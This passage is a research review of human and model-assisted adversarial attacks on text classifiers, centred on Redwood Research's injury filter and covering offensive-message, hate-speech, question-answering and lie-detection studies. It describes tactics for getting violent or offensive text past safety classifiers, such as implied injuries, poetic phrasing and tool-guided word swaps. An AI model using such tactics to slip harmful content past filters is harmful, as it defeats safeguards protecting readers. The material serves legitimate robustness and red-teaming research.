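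## Measuring how much time a suggestion tool saves

Time is the main cost for anyone who pays people to write adversarial examples, but You and Lowd did not plan to measure it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, needed thousands of such examples and built a tool with candidate words and highlighting for the contractors writing them. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) timed the contractors with and without the tool.

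### A filter for injuries in stories

Redwood's classifier checked the output of a program that read three sentences of a fan fiction story and wrote a fourth. The classifier estimated how likely the fourth sentence was to introduce an injury, and a filter discarded any sentence that scored above a set threshold. The researchers chose injuries as a stand-in for mistakes that a future AI system must not make even once, so they cared much more about missed injuries than false alarms. The classifier was a DeBERTa model with 304 million parameters, more than twice the size of the RoBERTa model in the film-review experiment.

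A sentence counted as injurious if, on the most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the story had suggested. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or cut, and illness and death counted. Implied injuries also counted, which gave writers many ways to get past the classifier.

Contractors had far more freedom than writers in the film-review experiment, because they could change the plot and characters as long as the last sentence still introduced an injury. At first, they wrote whole texts on a web page that showed the classifier's score, and could submit a text once the score fell below 5%. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, then paraphrased these texts to produce more. After that, contractors used the tool. Labellers who didn't know where a text came from decided whether it contained an injury.

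Surge AI, which supplied many of the contractors, found that the best attackers had a background in creative writing, some understanding of machine learning and the patience to keep trying. Euphemisms and double negatives failed, but poetic descriptions of an injury worked better. So did stating what had to happen to prevent an injury and then mentioning that it didn't happen. The timings therefore describe selected and practised writers rather than typical crowdworkers, and the same tool might save beginners more or less time.

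### What the tool offered

In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler describes three kinds of help. Contractors started from a text that already contained an injury, so they didn't have to invent a story. The tool highlighted in yellow the words with the highest gradient saliency, where a tiny change to the word's internal representation would affect the score most. Clicking a word opened a menu of replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. Contractors could also click between two words to insert a new one, or ignore the suggestions and type.

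A language model proposed the replacements by filling in the blank, much as in BAE. BAE selects a word automatically, but here the contractor decided whether the text still contained an injury. The tool has to score every word on a menu to sort it, so it may save the writer time but uses more queries.

One picture of the interface shows a story in which two scouts knock Blackbeard to the ground and he loses his sword. In the last sentence, a man tries to slash a boy. The score is 68.08%, and the contractor must bring it below 5.00%. The menu for "sword" includes "katana", "axe" and "hammer". All three make sense in the story, and none changes what happens in the last sentence, so the contractor could try the one at the top.

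Ziegler and colleagues also published a log of one attack. The original story is about a man who uses binoculars to look for survivors and expects to search "over a hundred bodies in that building alone".

| Time | Change | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3:27 | Original text | 67 |
| 3:35 | Suggested words near the start, then small manual repairs | 27 |
| 3:42 | Many suggested words | 6.6 |
| 3:42 | New clause, typed by hand | 11 |
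| 3:46 | Many suggested words | 0.59 |
| 3:46 | New ending, typed by hand | 7.2 |
| 3:48 | More suggested words | 0.34 |
| 3:49 | One phrase simplified by hand | 0.26 |
| 3:50 | Manual and suggested changes that lengthen the sentence | 0.20 |

The suggestions produced most of the large drops in the score, which rose twice when the writer added text by hand. The writer continued after reaching 0.59%, probably because Redwood's later tests used a limit of about 0.2%, much stricter than 5%.

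The finished text is odd, with stray capital letters and a man who now talks of "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies", which no longer clearly means he will search them. Labellers judged only whether a text contained an injury, so nobody measured how the tool affected grammar or naturalness. Readers in a study like Dyrmishi's would probably have suspected this text at once.

### Minutes per success

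A success in Redwood's timings is a text that gets past the classifier and labellers confirm is injurious. The timings therefore measure time per valid example, where "valid" means only that the label is correct. The table gives the average minutes per success, with 95% intervals in brackets. The retrained classifier was trained on texts from all three rounds. The saving is 1 minus the ratio of the time with the tool to the time without it, and its range is a rough estimate from the published intervals.

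| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) | 35% (19–48%) |
| Retrained | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) | 41% (12–60%) |

The tool saved 7 minutes per success on the original classifier and 18 on the retrained one. Neither result is likely to be due to chance, but the size of the saving is uncertain. The two ranges overlap so much that there is no good evidence the tool saves a larger share of the time when a classifier is harder to fool. Contractors also told Redwood that the task was much more frustrating without the tool.

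The true uncertainty is probably larger than the reported intervals. For its main evaluation, Redwood calculated intervals by resampling individual attempts, which treats them as independent. If it did the same here, the intervals don't fully reflect differences in skill between contractors. Ziegler and colleagues describe the comparison in a single paragraph and don't specify how many people took part, how Redwood divided them between the conditions or in what order they worked.

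The order matters because the figures of 13 and 26 minutes match results that Redwood already had from its main evaluation before it ran this comparison. If these are the same data, the contractors worked without the tool later, when they had more practice, so the table would underestimate the time saved. It could also overestimate the time saved if the writers without the tool had to invent their own stories. They are described only as working without "our rewrite tools", which may or may not include the starting texts.

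An earlier version of the paper reported a much larger effect, from an informal test with one contractor. This person produced a success every 20 minutes with the tool, but only one in 3.5 hours without it, which Ziegler and colleagues described as a factor of 10. A single success is too little data to estimate the average reliably. If successes come at random, one in 3.5 hours is compatible with a true average of one every 38 minutes, in which case the tool would have made the contractor about twice as fast.

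With the tool, the contractor in the informal test submitted a text every 7 minutes, but labellers confirmed an injury in only about one in three. Counting submissions instead of confirmed injuries would have made the contractor look almost three times as fast.

### Why the highlights and suggestions can't be separated

The contractors had either the whole tool or none of it, so the experiment can't separate the effects of its features. The saving could come almost entirely from the menus, with the yellow highlights adding nothing, or the highlights could be essential because they show people which menus to open. Ziegler and colleagues introduce the experiment as a test of the word suggestions, but their result applies to the whole tool. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), a later reassessment posted under the username dmz, Ziegler confirms that Redwood did not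 analyse the effectiveness of the individual features.

Even with the highlights hidden, a writer who tries the top suggestion for several words soon learns which ones influence the classifier if the menus are sorted by score. To isolate the effect of suggested vocabulary, a study would also need to put the menus in random order and remove the scores.

### What the labellers rejected

Contractors were supposed to submit only texts they believed contained an injury, but labellers often disagreed. The table's last column estimates the number of confirmed injuries from the first two columns.

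| Texts | Number | Labelled injurious (%) | Confirmed injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, for training | 1,492 | 46 | 690 |
| GPT-3 paraphrases, for training | 12,514 | 21 | 2,630 |
| Assisted, for training | 4,904 | 62 | 3,040 |
| Assisted, for testing | 1,584 | 84 | 1,330 |

Labellers therefore confirmed fewer than half of the manual "adversarial examples". The rest were either harmless sentences, which the classifier had judged correctly, or sentences the labeller was unsure about. Redwood still trained on all of them and treated the unsure ones as injurious, because it wanted a cautious classifier.

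In the reassessment, dmz gives the share of assisted training texts labelled positive as 79% instead of 62%. The most likely explanation is that the higher figure includes the "unsure" texts. If so, about 17% were unsure and 21% were harmless. Submissions went from 40% injurious, 30% unsure and 30% harmless at the start of the work to 70%, 20% and 10% by the end. Redwood had been showing contractors the labels for some of their texts and monitoring their results.

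This improvement makes it hard to credit the tool with the rise from 46% to 62%. The assisted writers also started from texts that already contained an injury, and they were not all the same people as the manual writers. Some of the manual texts came from a party that a friend of the project organised.

The further rise to 84% is probably not a real improvement. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling firm, labellers of the test texts could answer only "yes" or "no", and they accepted many borderline cases. If all the unsure training texts had been labelled "yes", the share there would have been 79%, close to the 84% in the test. The lack of an "unsure" option therefore made success in the test easier. If a fifth of the successes were really unsure cases, the 13 minutes with the tool would become about 16. The proportional saving would stay the same only if borderline texts were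 equally common without the tool.

### Borderline injuries and clear ones

Two people labelled each test text, and they disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial texts, compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones. In one text, a fighter kills an opponent with some difficulty, and a companion comments on it. In the fourth sentence, the fighter replies that the companion "made it look so damned easy yesterday". This implies that someone else died the day before, but a reader could easily miss the implication or disagree with it.

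Other indirect texts are clear to anyone who follows the story. In one, John promises to text Sara if he manages to wound a man, and to disguise the message as a remark about the weather. In the fourth sentence, he texts her that it looks like snow tomorrow. The classifier missed the connection. This failure is more interesting than disagreement over a vague hint.

The instructions encouraged vagueness. Contractors had to lower the score as far as they could while keeping an injury in the text, so they tended to write injuries that barely fit the definition. Ziegler, writing as dmz, says he doesn't blame them and suggests that Redwood should have rewarded the clearest injuries instead. The contractors also reused a handful of tactics, Ziegler told AXRP, so other weaknesses probably went unexplored.

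Researchers who looked for clear injuries that the classifier missed found some. After the paper came out, Nate Thomas of Redwood used the tool to write a peaceful garden scene followed by a sentence in which a man suddenly and violently dies, which then trails off into phrases about patrol boats and night-time spying. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass the filter. Thomas produced the odd phrases by replacing words with the tool's best suggestions over several rounds, and the whole attack took about 40 minutes.

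Redwood guesses that the tool saves much more time on clear injuries like this than on the contractors' borderline ones. That is plausible, because writers would be unlikely to think of adding patrol boats without seeing their effect on the score, but nobody timed the same task without the tool. The published comparison also has no ratings of how clear the injuries were in each condition, so part of the measured saving could come from writers with the tool settling for vaguer texts.

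In a comment under the reassessment, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 missed the violence in Thomas's example when asked directly but found it when asked to go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that one would expect another model to get it right, since he had tailored the text to Redwood's classifier. A fair test would let people attack GPT-3 with the tool, but that would need some changes because a step-by-step answer doesn't provide a single score from which to calculate highlights.

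### What retraining changed

Redwood wanted the adversarial texts for training. To make a fair comparison, it kept the training set at 166,210 texts by replacing ordinary stories with adversarial ones. Redwood trained the final classifier on 18,910 adversarial texts, about a quarter of which came from writers who had the tool.

| | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per success without the tool | 20 | 44 |
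| Minutes per success with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless ordinary sentences rejected (%) | 25.5 | 24.5 |

Retraining roughly doubled the time an attack took. Contractors with the tool needed longer against the new classifier than contractors without it had needed against the old one. The main evaluation, which had a more careful design, supports this result. Over 14 days, Redwood assigned each contractor a different classifier from day to day, in random order and without telling them which one it was. The time per success rose with each batch of adversarial texts added to the training data, so the assisted texts alone do not explain the doubling.

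On ordinary stories, retraining made no measurable difference to the number of missed injuries, but with only two misses, the test could hardly have detected one. Halving the true error rate would have lowered the expected number only from two to one. The small drop in false alarms may partly reflect a slightly different threshold. Both classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. That would be unacceptable in many filters, but a story program can write another sentence, and readers liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones.

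The retrained classifier also caught most of the texts that had fooled earlier versions. Texts written to fool the retrained classifier worked nearly as well on those earlier versions, which suggests that its remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones that retraining had not fixed.

The classifier may not have become better at recognising injuries. In the reassessment, dmz suspects that much of the gain came from learning to detect signs of the contractors' texts, such as unusual wording. A follow-up check fits this explanation, because the classifier gave a score below 50% to more than 99% of the assisted texts it had not trained on, although most such texts contained injuries. It could still reject many of them because the filter's threshold was only about 0.2%. A slight rise in score from odd wording would be enough to cross that threshold, and an attacker who wrote more natural text might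 not trigger the filter.

Redwood had hoped for a system that never let an injury through, as far as anyone could tell. In its reassessment, Redwood concedes that the project "fell well short" and that it had first announced the results too positively. Its main practical suggestion is to retrain more often. Redwood updated the classifier only once while collecting the assisted texts, so contractors could keep repeating a tactic that worked. With smaller batches and more rounds, as in other projects, each tactic would have stopped working sooner and contractors would have had to find new ones.

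### Trying to replace the human attackers

Redwood also tried to train a language model to write the attacks, but this was hard because no program could reliably check whether a text contained an injury. Ziegler and colleagues argue that if a model could do this better than the classifier, Redwood should have used that model as the classifier.

Redwood therefore trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded a language model for writing texts on which the two gave very different answers. One classifier had to be wrong about each such text, but often it had flagged a harmless sentence, which was less useful to find than a missed injury. The language model also tended to write the same few kinds of text. Redwood dropped the idea without rigorously measuring how well it worked, so the failure is weak evidence about how well language models can attack classifiers, especially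 the much more capable models available now.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that such a model could still be useful if people labelled what it wrote, since their labels would add information the classifier lacked. Ziegler agreed that the paper had perhaps overstated its argument. He still doubted that a model with the same knowledge as the classifier could reliably find its mistakes, but thought it could pick out texts worth showing to people.

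GPT-3 wrote the paraphrases and people checked them, so the work was already divided in a similar way. Only about one paraphrase in five contained an injury. But checking a text takes much less time than writing one, and the paraphrases provided nearly four times as many confirmed injuries as the manually written texts.

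## Asking people to write new text, alone or with a language model's suggestions

Redwood's contractors could change almost anything in a story, but those who used the tool still started from an existing text. In many other projects, people start from scratch. They choose a true label, or the researchers assign one, and they write any text with that label that the target classifier will misclassify.

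An attacker has more freedom when writing a new text than when editing an existing one. Someone writing a new film review, for example, can choose a subject or phrasing that the classifier handles badly, without having to work around existing words. But a new text has no original to compare it with, so raters cannot check whether the meaning has been preserved. They can only judge whether the text has the label the writer intended.

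Success rates also mean something different when people write new text. In the film-review experiment, the researchers supplied the reviews, so the 49% success rate partly reflects how hard those reviews were to flip. People who write their own text choose what goes into the test, and a writer who finds one weakness can use it repeatedly. Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DynaSent*, warn that workers tend to find a strategy and repeat it, which leaves patterns in the data that have little to do with the task.

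In their own project, workers attacked a RoBERTa classifier that labels sentences as positive, negative or neutral. Some wrote from scratch, while others got a real sentence that they could edit until it fooled the classifier. The edited sentences were closer to ordinary ones in length and variety of words than those written from scratch. Five other people then labelled each sentence, and it received a final label only if at least three agreed.

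### Three rounds of offensive messages

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues had crowdworkers attack a classifier that detects offensive messages, retrained it on the messages that got through, and repeated the process. The first classifier was a BERT model trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers had to write messages that the classifier would label safe but that would not be acceptable in a friendly conversation with a stranger online. They could earn up to five points per game, with two tries for each point, but the points had no cash value.

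From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one. Each round produced 1,000 messages for training. In a final round, workers saw part of a conversation and had to write an offensive reply.

| Round | Average points (of 5) | Got past the original classifier (%) | Got past both classifiers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 74.3 | – |
| 2 | 2.56 | 75.8 | 31.1 |
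| 3 | 1.60 | 83.2 | 18.3 |
| Replies in a conversation | 2.89 | 94.5 | 76.8 |

The original classifier passed at least as many messages in the later rounds as in the first, so the writers had not become worse at the task. Their scores fell because the retrained classifiers caught messages that the original one missed.

Writers fooled the classifier more easily in the conversation round because it had learned from single messages. An encouraging "yes", harmless alone, becomes harmful as an answer to someone who asks whether to hurt themselves. How much easier the round was is unclear, because the share of messages that got through doesn't match the average score. If a share *s* of messages gets through and writers have two tries per point, they should average about 5 × (1 − (1 − *s*)²) points. This formula gives 4.7, 2.6 and 1.7 for the first three rounds, close to the actual scores, but it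 gives 4.7 for the conversation round, where the actual score was 2.89. Some workers may have left games unfinished, or one of the figures may be wrong.

These are raw success rates, because a message counted as offensive if its writer thought it was. Dinan and colleagues say the collected messages were clearly offensive, but they report a check by two other workers only for the harmless messages they added to the training data.

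They also collected 3,000 offensive messages from people who had no classifier to beat. About 18% of these contained swear words, compared with 1% to 3% of the messages from the adversarial rounds, which used more negation. In a blind comparison of 100 messages of each kind, the adversarial ones also used figurative language more often (19 against 11) and more often required knowledge of the world (14 against 8), though differences of that size could be due to chance.

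Training on the adversarial messages made the classifier better at detecting new ones but caused more false alarms on the original Wikipedia comments. On new adversarial messages, the final classifier scored 67.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed messages and false alarms, while one trained on the ordinary offensive messages scored 41.8. On the Wikipedia comments, 71% of those the final classifier flagged were offensive, down from 85% for the first classifier, though it caught slightly more of the offensive ones, 86% instead of 82%.

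### Four rounds of hate speech

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, used 20 trained annotators instead of anonymous crowdworkers and collected about 41,000 texts over four months. The annotators tried to make a RoBERTa classifier miss hateful texts or flag harmless ones. The researchers trained the first version of the classifier on 11 existing datasets with nearly 470,000 entries.

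The error rate in the next table is the share of all texts in a round that the current classifier mislabelled. Agreement ranges from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete) and is based on annotators' checks of each other's new texts.

| Round | What annotators wrote | Error rate (%) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Texts of their own invention | 54.7 | – |
| 2 | Texts based on known weaknesses, and edits | 34.3 | 0.82 |
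| 3 | Texts inspired by real hateful posts, and edits | 27.8 | 0.55 |
| 4 | The same, each annotator with an assigned target group | 27.7 | 0.52 |

The error rate fell from 54.7% to 34.3% after the first round. This drop looks like the one Dinan and colleagues found, but the task changed at the same time. From round 2 on, half the texts were edits that reversed the true label of an existing text with as few changes as possible. Annotators made these edits without seeing the classifier's response, and the error rates include them, so they may account for some of the drop.

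A fixed set of texts gives better evidence of improvement than the error rate in each round, because the annotators were also gaining experience. The error rate was flat in the last two rounds, but the classifier may still have been improving. On the test texts from round 4, the first classifier scored 60.9 out of 100 and the last one 76.0. Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 test sentences, rose from 60% to 95%. HateCheck is not a fully independent test, because the list of weaknesses that annotators received in round 2 covers many of the same tricks.

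Vidgen and colleagues checked labels more thoroughly than Dinan and colleagues did. In the first round, a second annotator read every text, experts reviewed 1,011 disputed ones, and the project discarded 385. Later, three to five people read each new text that had fooled the classifier. Annotators agreed less as the texts became subtler. Implicit hostility made up 15% of the hateful texts in round 2 and 29% in round 4, and people often disagree about whether such texts are hateful. As in Redwood's project, the texts that were hardest for the classifier were also the hardest for people to label.

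Some annotators exploited one weakness many times by writing a template and changing only the group it named. Vidgen and colleagues banned this after the second round. They also found that the classifier did well on new texts by annotators whose work it had trained on, but substantially worse on texts by others. It had evidently learned the habits of particular writers, so they tested all later versions partly on texts by annotators whose work was not in the training data. Redwood found that attacks took twice as long after retraining, but did not check this with new writers.

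### Whether a model to beat makes better training data

Both projects assume that texts written against a model are more useful for training than ordinary ones. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested this by randomly assigning people to write one kind or the other. The models answered questions by selecting words from a short passage rather than assigning labels. A writer succeeded when the model selected the wrong words, and other people had to confirm the right answer.

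Each writer read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and wrote five questions about it. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and a third group wrote without a model to fool. Everyone earned $0.75 per passage, and the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

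For the comparison with BERT, the researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number of questions on each passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of questions by the same writers, whether or not they had fooled BERT. The third contained questions from the people who wrote without a model. The table shows how many questions a RoBERTa model answered exactly right after training on each set, averaged over the tests in each row.

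| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT (%) | Trained on random questions by the same writers (%) | Trained on questions written without a model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three earlier adversarial sets | 32.8 | 33.5 | 24.3 |
| Twelve other sets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

Training on adversarial questions improved scores on other adversarial questions but lowered them on most of the twelve other test sets. DROP was an exception. Models scored 24.4% on it after training on questions written without a model and 38.1% after training on the random adversarial questions, but people had also written DROP's questions against a model.

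The kinds of questions people wrote help explain the pattern. Writers who faced BERT asked fewer questions about dates and people, probably because they saw that BERT answered these well. A model trained on their questions therefore gets fewer examples of some of the most common kinds.

Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model matters more than succeeding, since the random selection did better than the successful questions on both kinds of test. Writers' mistakes may partly explain the difference. When a writer marks the wrong answer, the question usually counts as a success, because a model that answers correctly disagrees with the writer. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, so the successful questions probably contain more of these mistakes than the random selection does.

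Bartolo and colleagues also assigned writers at random in the same year, but got a different result. Training on questions from writers who were trying to beat a model raised the score on a similar broad collection from 52.0 to 58.8. Three people checked every question, and the researchers trained on only 2,000 questions per group. Adversarial writing may help most when data are scarce and carefully checked, but no experiment has tested this by varying both.

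### Showing writers the model's guesses

The writers in these projects saw little more than whether an attack had worked. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) gave their writers much more information in *Trick Me If You Can*. Those writers were enthusiasts of Quizbowl, a competition in which a moderator reads out a paragraph of clues, from hardest to easiest, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. The targets were again question-answering models, one that searched for matching words in older questions and one that was a small neural network.

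As an author typed, the page listed the model's five best guesses, marked where the model first answered correctly, and highlighted the words behind its guess. In one example, the answer is Brahms. The author begins with a clue that names Karl Ferdinand Pohl, an archivist, and the model immediately answers correctly. The author notices that Wikipedia's article on Brahms mentions Pohl, and replaces the name with Pohl's job. The model now guesses Chopin. Later it recognises the title of a piece by Brahms, so the author gives the title in German.

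In total, 115 authors wrote 1,213 questions. To check that these were fair, Wallace and colleagues had experienced players answer 60 of them mixed with 60 from a national school championship. Players answered the new questions earlier and got 89.7% of them right, compared with 84.2% of the others. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The accuracy of a model that nobody had targeted dropped from 54.1% to 32.4% on the first-round questions. A stronger system had beaten a team of experts 475 to 200 on ordinary questions, but lost 300 to 30 to a comparable team on the new ones.

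The questions were therefore valid and hard for the models of 2018, but it is unclear whether the display made them hard, because every author used it. In the edit logs, one author replaced the highlighted word "molecules" with "species" and the model no longer answered correctly, while another kept changing highlighted words without success and gave up. Several authors said in interviews that the display was most useful for showing which clues were overused, which is different from finding a weakness in how a model reads. Another common tactic, found in 26% of a sample of 100 questions, also did not depend on such a weakness. It was to use facts missing from the model's training data, which anyone who had not read them would also get wrong.

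### Suggesting whole questions

Bartolo and colleagues randomly assigned crowdworkers to 20 groups. Eighteen groups each had a different kind of help, and two had none. They collected 2,000 confirmed questions from each group. The target was an ELECTRA model that answers questions about a passage, one of the most robust available in 2021.

Assisted writers could click a button to get a question from BART, a language model trained on existing questions. They could accept it, change it, ask for another or ignore it. In some conditions the program offered the questions to which BART gave the highest probability. In others it first ran the target model on the candidates and offered those it answered worst. A third method offered those on which the target model's confidence was lowest. Some writers also got suggested answers.

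In this table, a valid success is a question that the target answered wrongly and other workers confirmed was correct. The suggestions for writers who were trying to beat a model came from a version of BART trained on earlier adversarial questions, and the other suggestions came from a version trained on ordinary questions.

| Model to beat | Suggestions | Median seconds per question | Valid successes (%) | Minutes per valid success |
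|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 57.2 | 0.63 | 192 |
| No | Likeliest questions | 37.5 | 0.62 | 145 |
| No | Questions the target answered worst | 55.6 | 4.02 | 29 |
| Yes | None | 61.5 | 1.86 | 81 |
| Yes | Likeliest questions | 54.2 | 3.09 | 41 |
| Yes | Questions the target answered worst | 63.9 | 6.30 | 21 |
| Yes | Likeliest questions, with answers | 38.5 | 5.63 | 16 |
| Yes | Questions the target answered worst, with answers | 44.2 | 9.46 | 11 |

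With the best kind of help, writers needed about a seventh as much time per valid success as unassisted writers. This is the strongest evidence so far that suggestions can save time, because the experiment had random assignment, an unassisted group and independent checks. The paper's summary gives a 30% gain in speed and a fivefold gain in successes, but no condition in the table had the largest gain in both. The fastest group spent 37% less time per question than unassisted writers and had three times their success rate, while the group with five times the success rate spent 28% less time.

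How the program chose its suggestions mattered a great deal. Writers with no model to beat and no bonus succeeded 4.02% of the time when they were given questions that the target had answered badly, compared with 1.86% for writers who were trying to beat the model without suggestions. Much of the benefit must therefore come from the program's search, while the person decides whether a question makes sense and repairs it if necessary. Bartolo and colleagues describe the version with suggested answers as close to a checking task.

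None of the 20 conditions used BART's questions without a writer, so we can't tell from the experiment how much people added to them. Writers clearly didn't accept every suggestion. If every question had been an unedited suggestion that the target got wrong, and all of them had been valid, the success rate would have been near 100%, not 9%. Writers also asked for less than one suggestion per question on average, so they wrote some questions without any suggestion.

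Conditions with higher success rates did not always produce better training data. Models trained on questions from the condition with a 9.46% success rate scored 36.2 on a set of earlier questions written to fool BERT, while models trained on questions from the condition with a 5.63% rate scored 40.3. Training on questions from unassisted writers with a model to beat gave a score of 34.2. On the broad collection, training on these unassisted writers' questions gave 58.8. No assisted condition reached that score, although one came very close.

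### Having a language model propose tests

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, had a program do even more of the writing. Their tool, AdaTest, starts from a few short texts on one topic, each with a rule about the label it should or should not get. The tool prompts GPT-3 with up to seven of these to generate dozens of similar ones. It runs the new texts through the target, puts the worst failures first, and shows the top few to the user, who keeps the valid ones. The kept texts become examples for the next round, so the proposals move towards texts that are valid and hard for the target.

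One user tested how a commercial sentiment classifier handled negation. The classifier rated "This is not good" 0% likely to be positive. Over several rounds, the user accepted "I didn't think the pizza was any good" (28%), a similar sentence about Thai escargot (60%) and finally "I didn't think the eggs were very good" (94%). The user only had to recognize that these were all complaints.

Ribeiro and Lundberg tested AdaTest with ten people with a background in machine learning. They looked for failures in the sentiment classifier and in GPT-2, which continued a text instead of labelling it. They had eight minutes for each task and used either AdaTest or CheckList, the tool for writing sentence templates. The order of the tools was random, and both showed the target's scores immediately. Excluding invalid tests and near-duplicates, the experts found about five times as many failures per minute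 with AdaTest as with CheckList.

The other study had 24 participants with no technical background, half of them progressive and half conservative. They looked for acceptable political statements that Perspective, a classifier used to moderate comments, would label toxic. For five minutes they wrote statements themselves and saw the score change with every keystroke. Then they used AdaTest for ten minutes and found failures about ten times as fast. Everyone used the manual tool first, so some of this improvement could come from practice, and the experts' fivefold gain is more reliable.

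This study also shows how much a text's true label can depend on who wrote it. Participants wrote statements for their own political side and, in another part of the study, for the opposing side. Other people then judged whether they could imagine posting the statements written for their own side, and they accepted about twice as many when the writer shared their politics. Someone who writes an attack in another group's voice may therefore believe a label is correct when that group would reject it.

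AdaTest gave users no way to record such doubts. A later version, described in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), adds a "Not sure" button, which Redwood's labellers lacked in their final test. It also suggests new topics separately from new texts, which could help users who keep exploring one weakness. In one audit, the user wrote about sanitation workers, and the sentiment classifier wrongly labelled four of six sentences as negative.

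With AdaTest, people still decide what counts as a failure, whereas the language model in Pfründer and colleagues' experiment attacked without human help.

### Measuring whether a text is harder for models than for people

Wallace and colleagues had to hold a tournament to show that their questions were hard for models but not for people. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) turns this comparison into a score, again for question-answering models. The score relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test taker's skill and each question's difficulty.

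Let β be the skill of a person or a model, θ the difficulty of a question, and γ how sharply the question separates skilled from unskilled answerers. The chance of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

An answerer whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The margin μ is the value of *P* for a typical skilled person minus its value for a typical skilled model, where "skilled" means above the average of one's own group. The full score is

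AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Here δ measures how much the most skilled people's chances differ, and is meant to penalise ambiguous questions. The bonus κ rewards questions that reveal a lot about skill. Sung and colleagues define κ using the area under a curve, but for positive γ that area equals γ, so κ = 1 − e^(−γ).

Suppose a question has θ = 0.5 and γ = 1.5, the typical skilled person has β = 1.5, and the typical skilled model has β = 0. The person has an 82% chance of answering correctly and the model has a 32% chance, so μ is 0.50. With δ = 0.1 and κ = 0.78, the score is about 0.80. A negative score would mean the question is easier for models.

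The penalty for ambiguity is weak. Since chances lie between 0 and 1, δ cannot exceed 0.5, so it can never reduce a score by more than a third. It averaged at most 0.11 in each of the four question sets that Sung and colleagues compared. Ambiguous questions score low mainly because their margin is small. Sung and colleagues give the example "What is a capital of Georgia?", which has one answer for the US state and another for the country. Skill hardly affects who gives the expected answer, so γ is close to 0, everyone's chance is close to 50%, and the margin is almost zero.

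Sung and colleagues also collected AdvQA, a new set of questions, through an interface that showed writers the answers of several models and the words that influenced them. To support this design, they cite You and Lowd's claim that collaboration strengthens attacks, but again no group wrote without the help. Trivia experts wrote 399 questions in spring 2023, and 182 remained after editing and complaints from players. AdvQA scored 0.31, the questions by Wallace and colleagues 0.13, and the other two sets below zero. The interface may have contributed to AdvQA's higher score, but so may the writers' skill and the strict selection.

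The measure is expensive because it needs many people to answer every question. The formula would also have to change for a classifier with two labels, because it lets the chance of a correct answer fall to zero, while guessing between two labels is right half the time. Sung's dissertation at the University of Maryland, *Creating and Evaluating Human-grounded AI Tools for Challenging and Trustworthy Text*, introduces a measure of this kind in its first chapter. A later chapter also accounts for confidence, which AdvScore does not, and finds that models were generally more overconfident than people when they were wrong.

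The score also shows how quickly such texts go out of date. When Sung and colleagues recalculated it with the models available each year, the questions by Wallace and colleagues had the highest score of the four sets in 2020, but their score dropped sharply by 2024. The two sets with negative scores had been easier for models than for people since 2022. AdvQA's score declined least, but its value of 0.31 was calculated with models no newer than 2024, and its questions were written to fool much weaker models.

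## Comparing people with a language model at rewriting statements

When a writer edits a language model's suggestions, the result reflects the work of both, so researchers who want to compare the two have to give each the whole task. Pfründer and colleagues did this in their lie-detection experiment of May 2026, with 330 people and 330 runs of Llama 3.3, an open 70-billion-parameter model from 2024.

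### The same instructions for both

The rewritten statements are short personal stories from the Hippocorpus dataset. Some people described a memorable event from their own lives and summarised it in a few sentences. Others saw only the summary and made up a story to match. Pfründer and colleagues call the first kind truthful and the second deceptive, although the people who made up stories were following instructions and had no listener to mislead. The researchers cut each story to about 500 characters and trained ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, to tell the two kinds apart. It correctly labelled 78% of 505 unseen stories.

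The attacks used only the 262 stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence, so that no label would flip after a trivial change. An attacker had up to ten attempts, and the attack ended as soon as the label flipped. Each rewrite had to keep the story's meaning, be grammatical and natural, and stay within 20 words of the original length. Llama's prompt closely followed the instructions for people. People took a median of 26 minutes.

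To check the meaning, a separate group of 349 people read the summary behind a story, then either the original or a rewrite, and rated from 1 to 5 how realistically the text followed from the summary. After all exclusions, 223 human attacks and 278 Llama attacks remained.

### Lies that read as true, truths that read as lies

The success rates are almost the same overall, at 52% for people and 54% for Llama, but they differ enormously by direction.

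| | Lies labelled truthful (%) | Truths labelled deceptive (%) | Drop in confidence, lies (points) | Drop in confidence, truths (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7 | 52.2 | 39.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6 | 4.2 | 58.8 | 8.9 |

People were equally good at rewriting lies to look true and truths to look like lies. Llama made nine in ten lies look true but only 5 of 118 truths look like lies.

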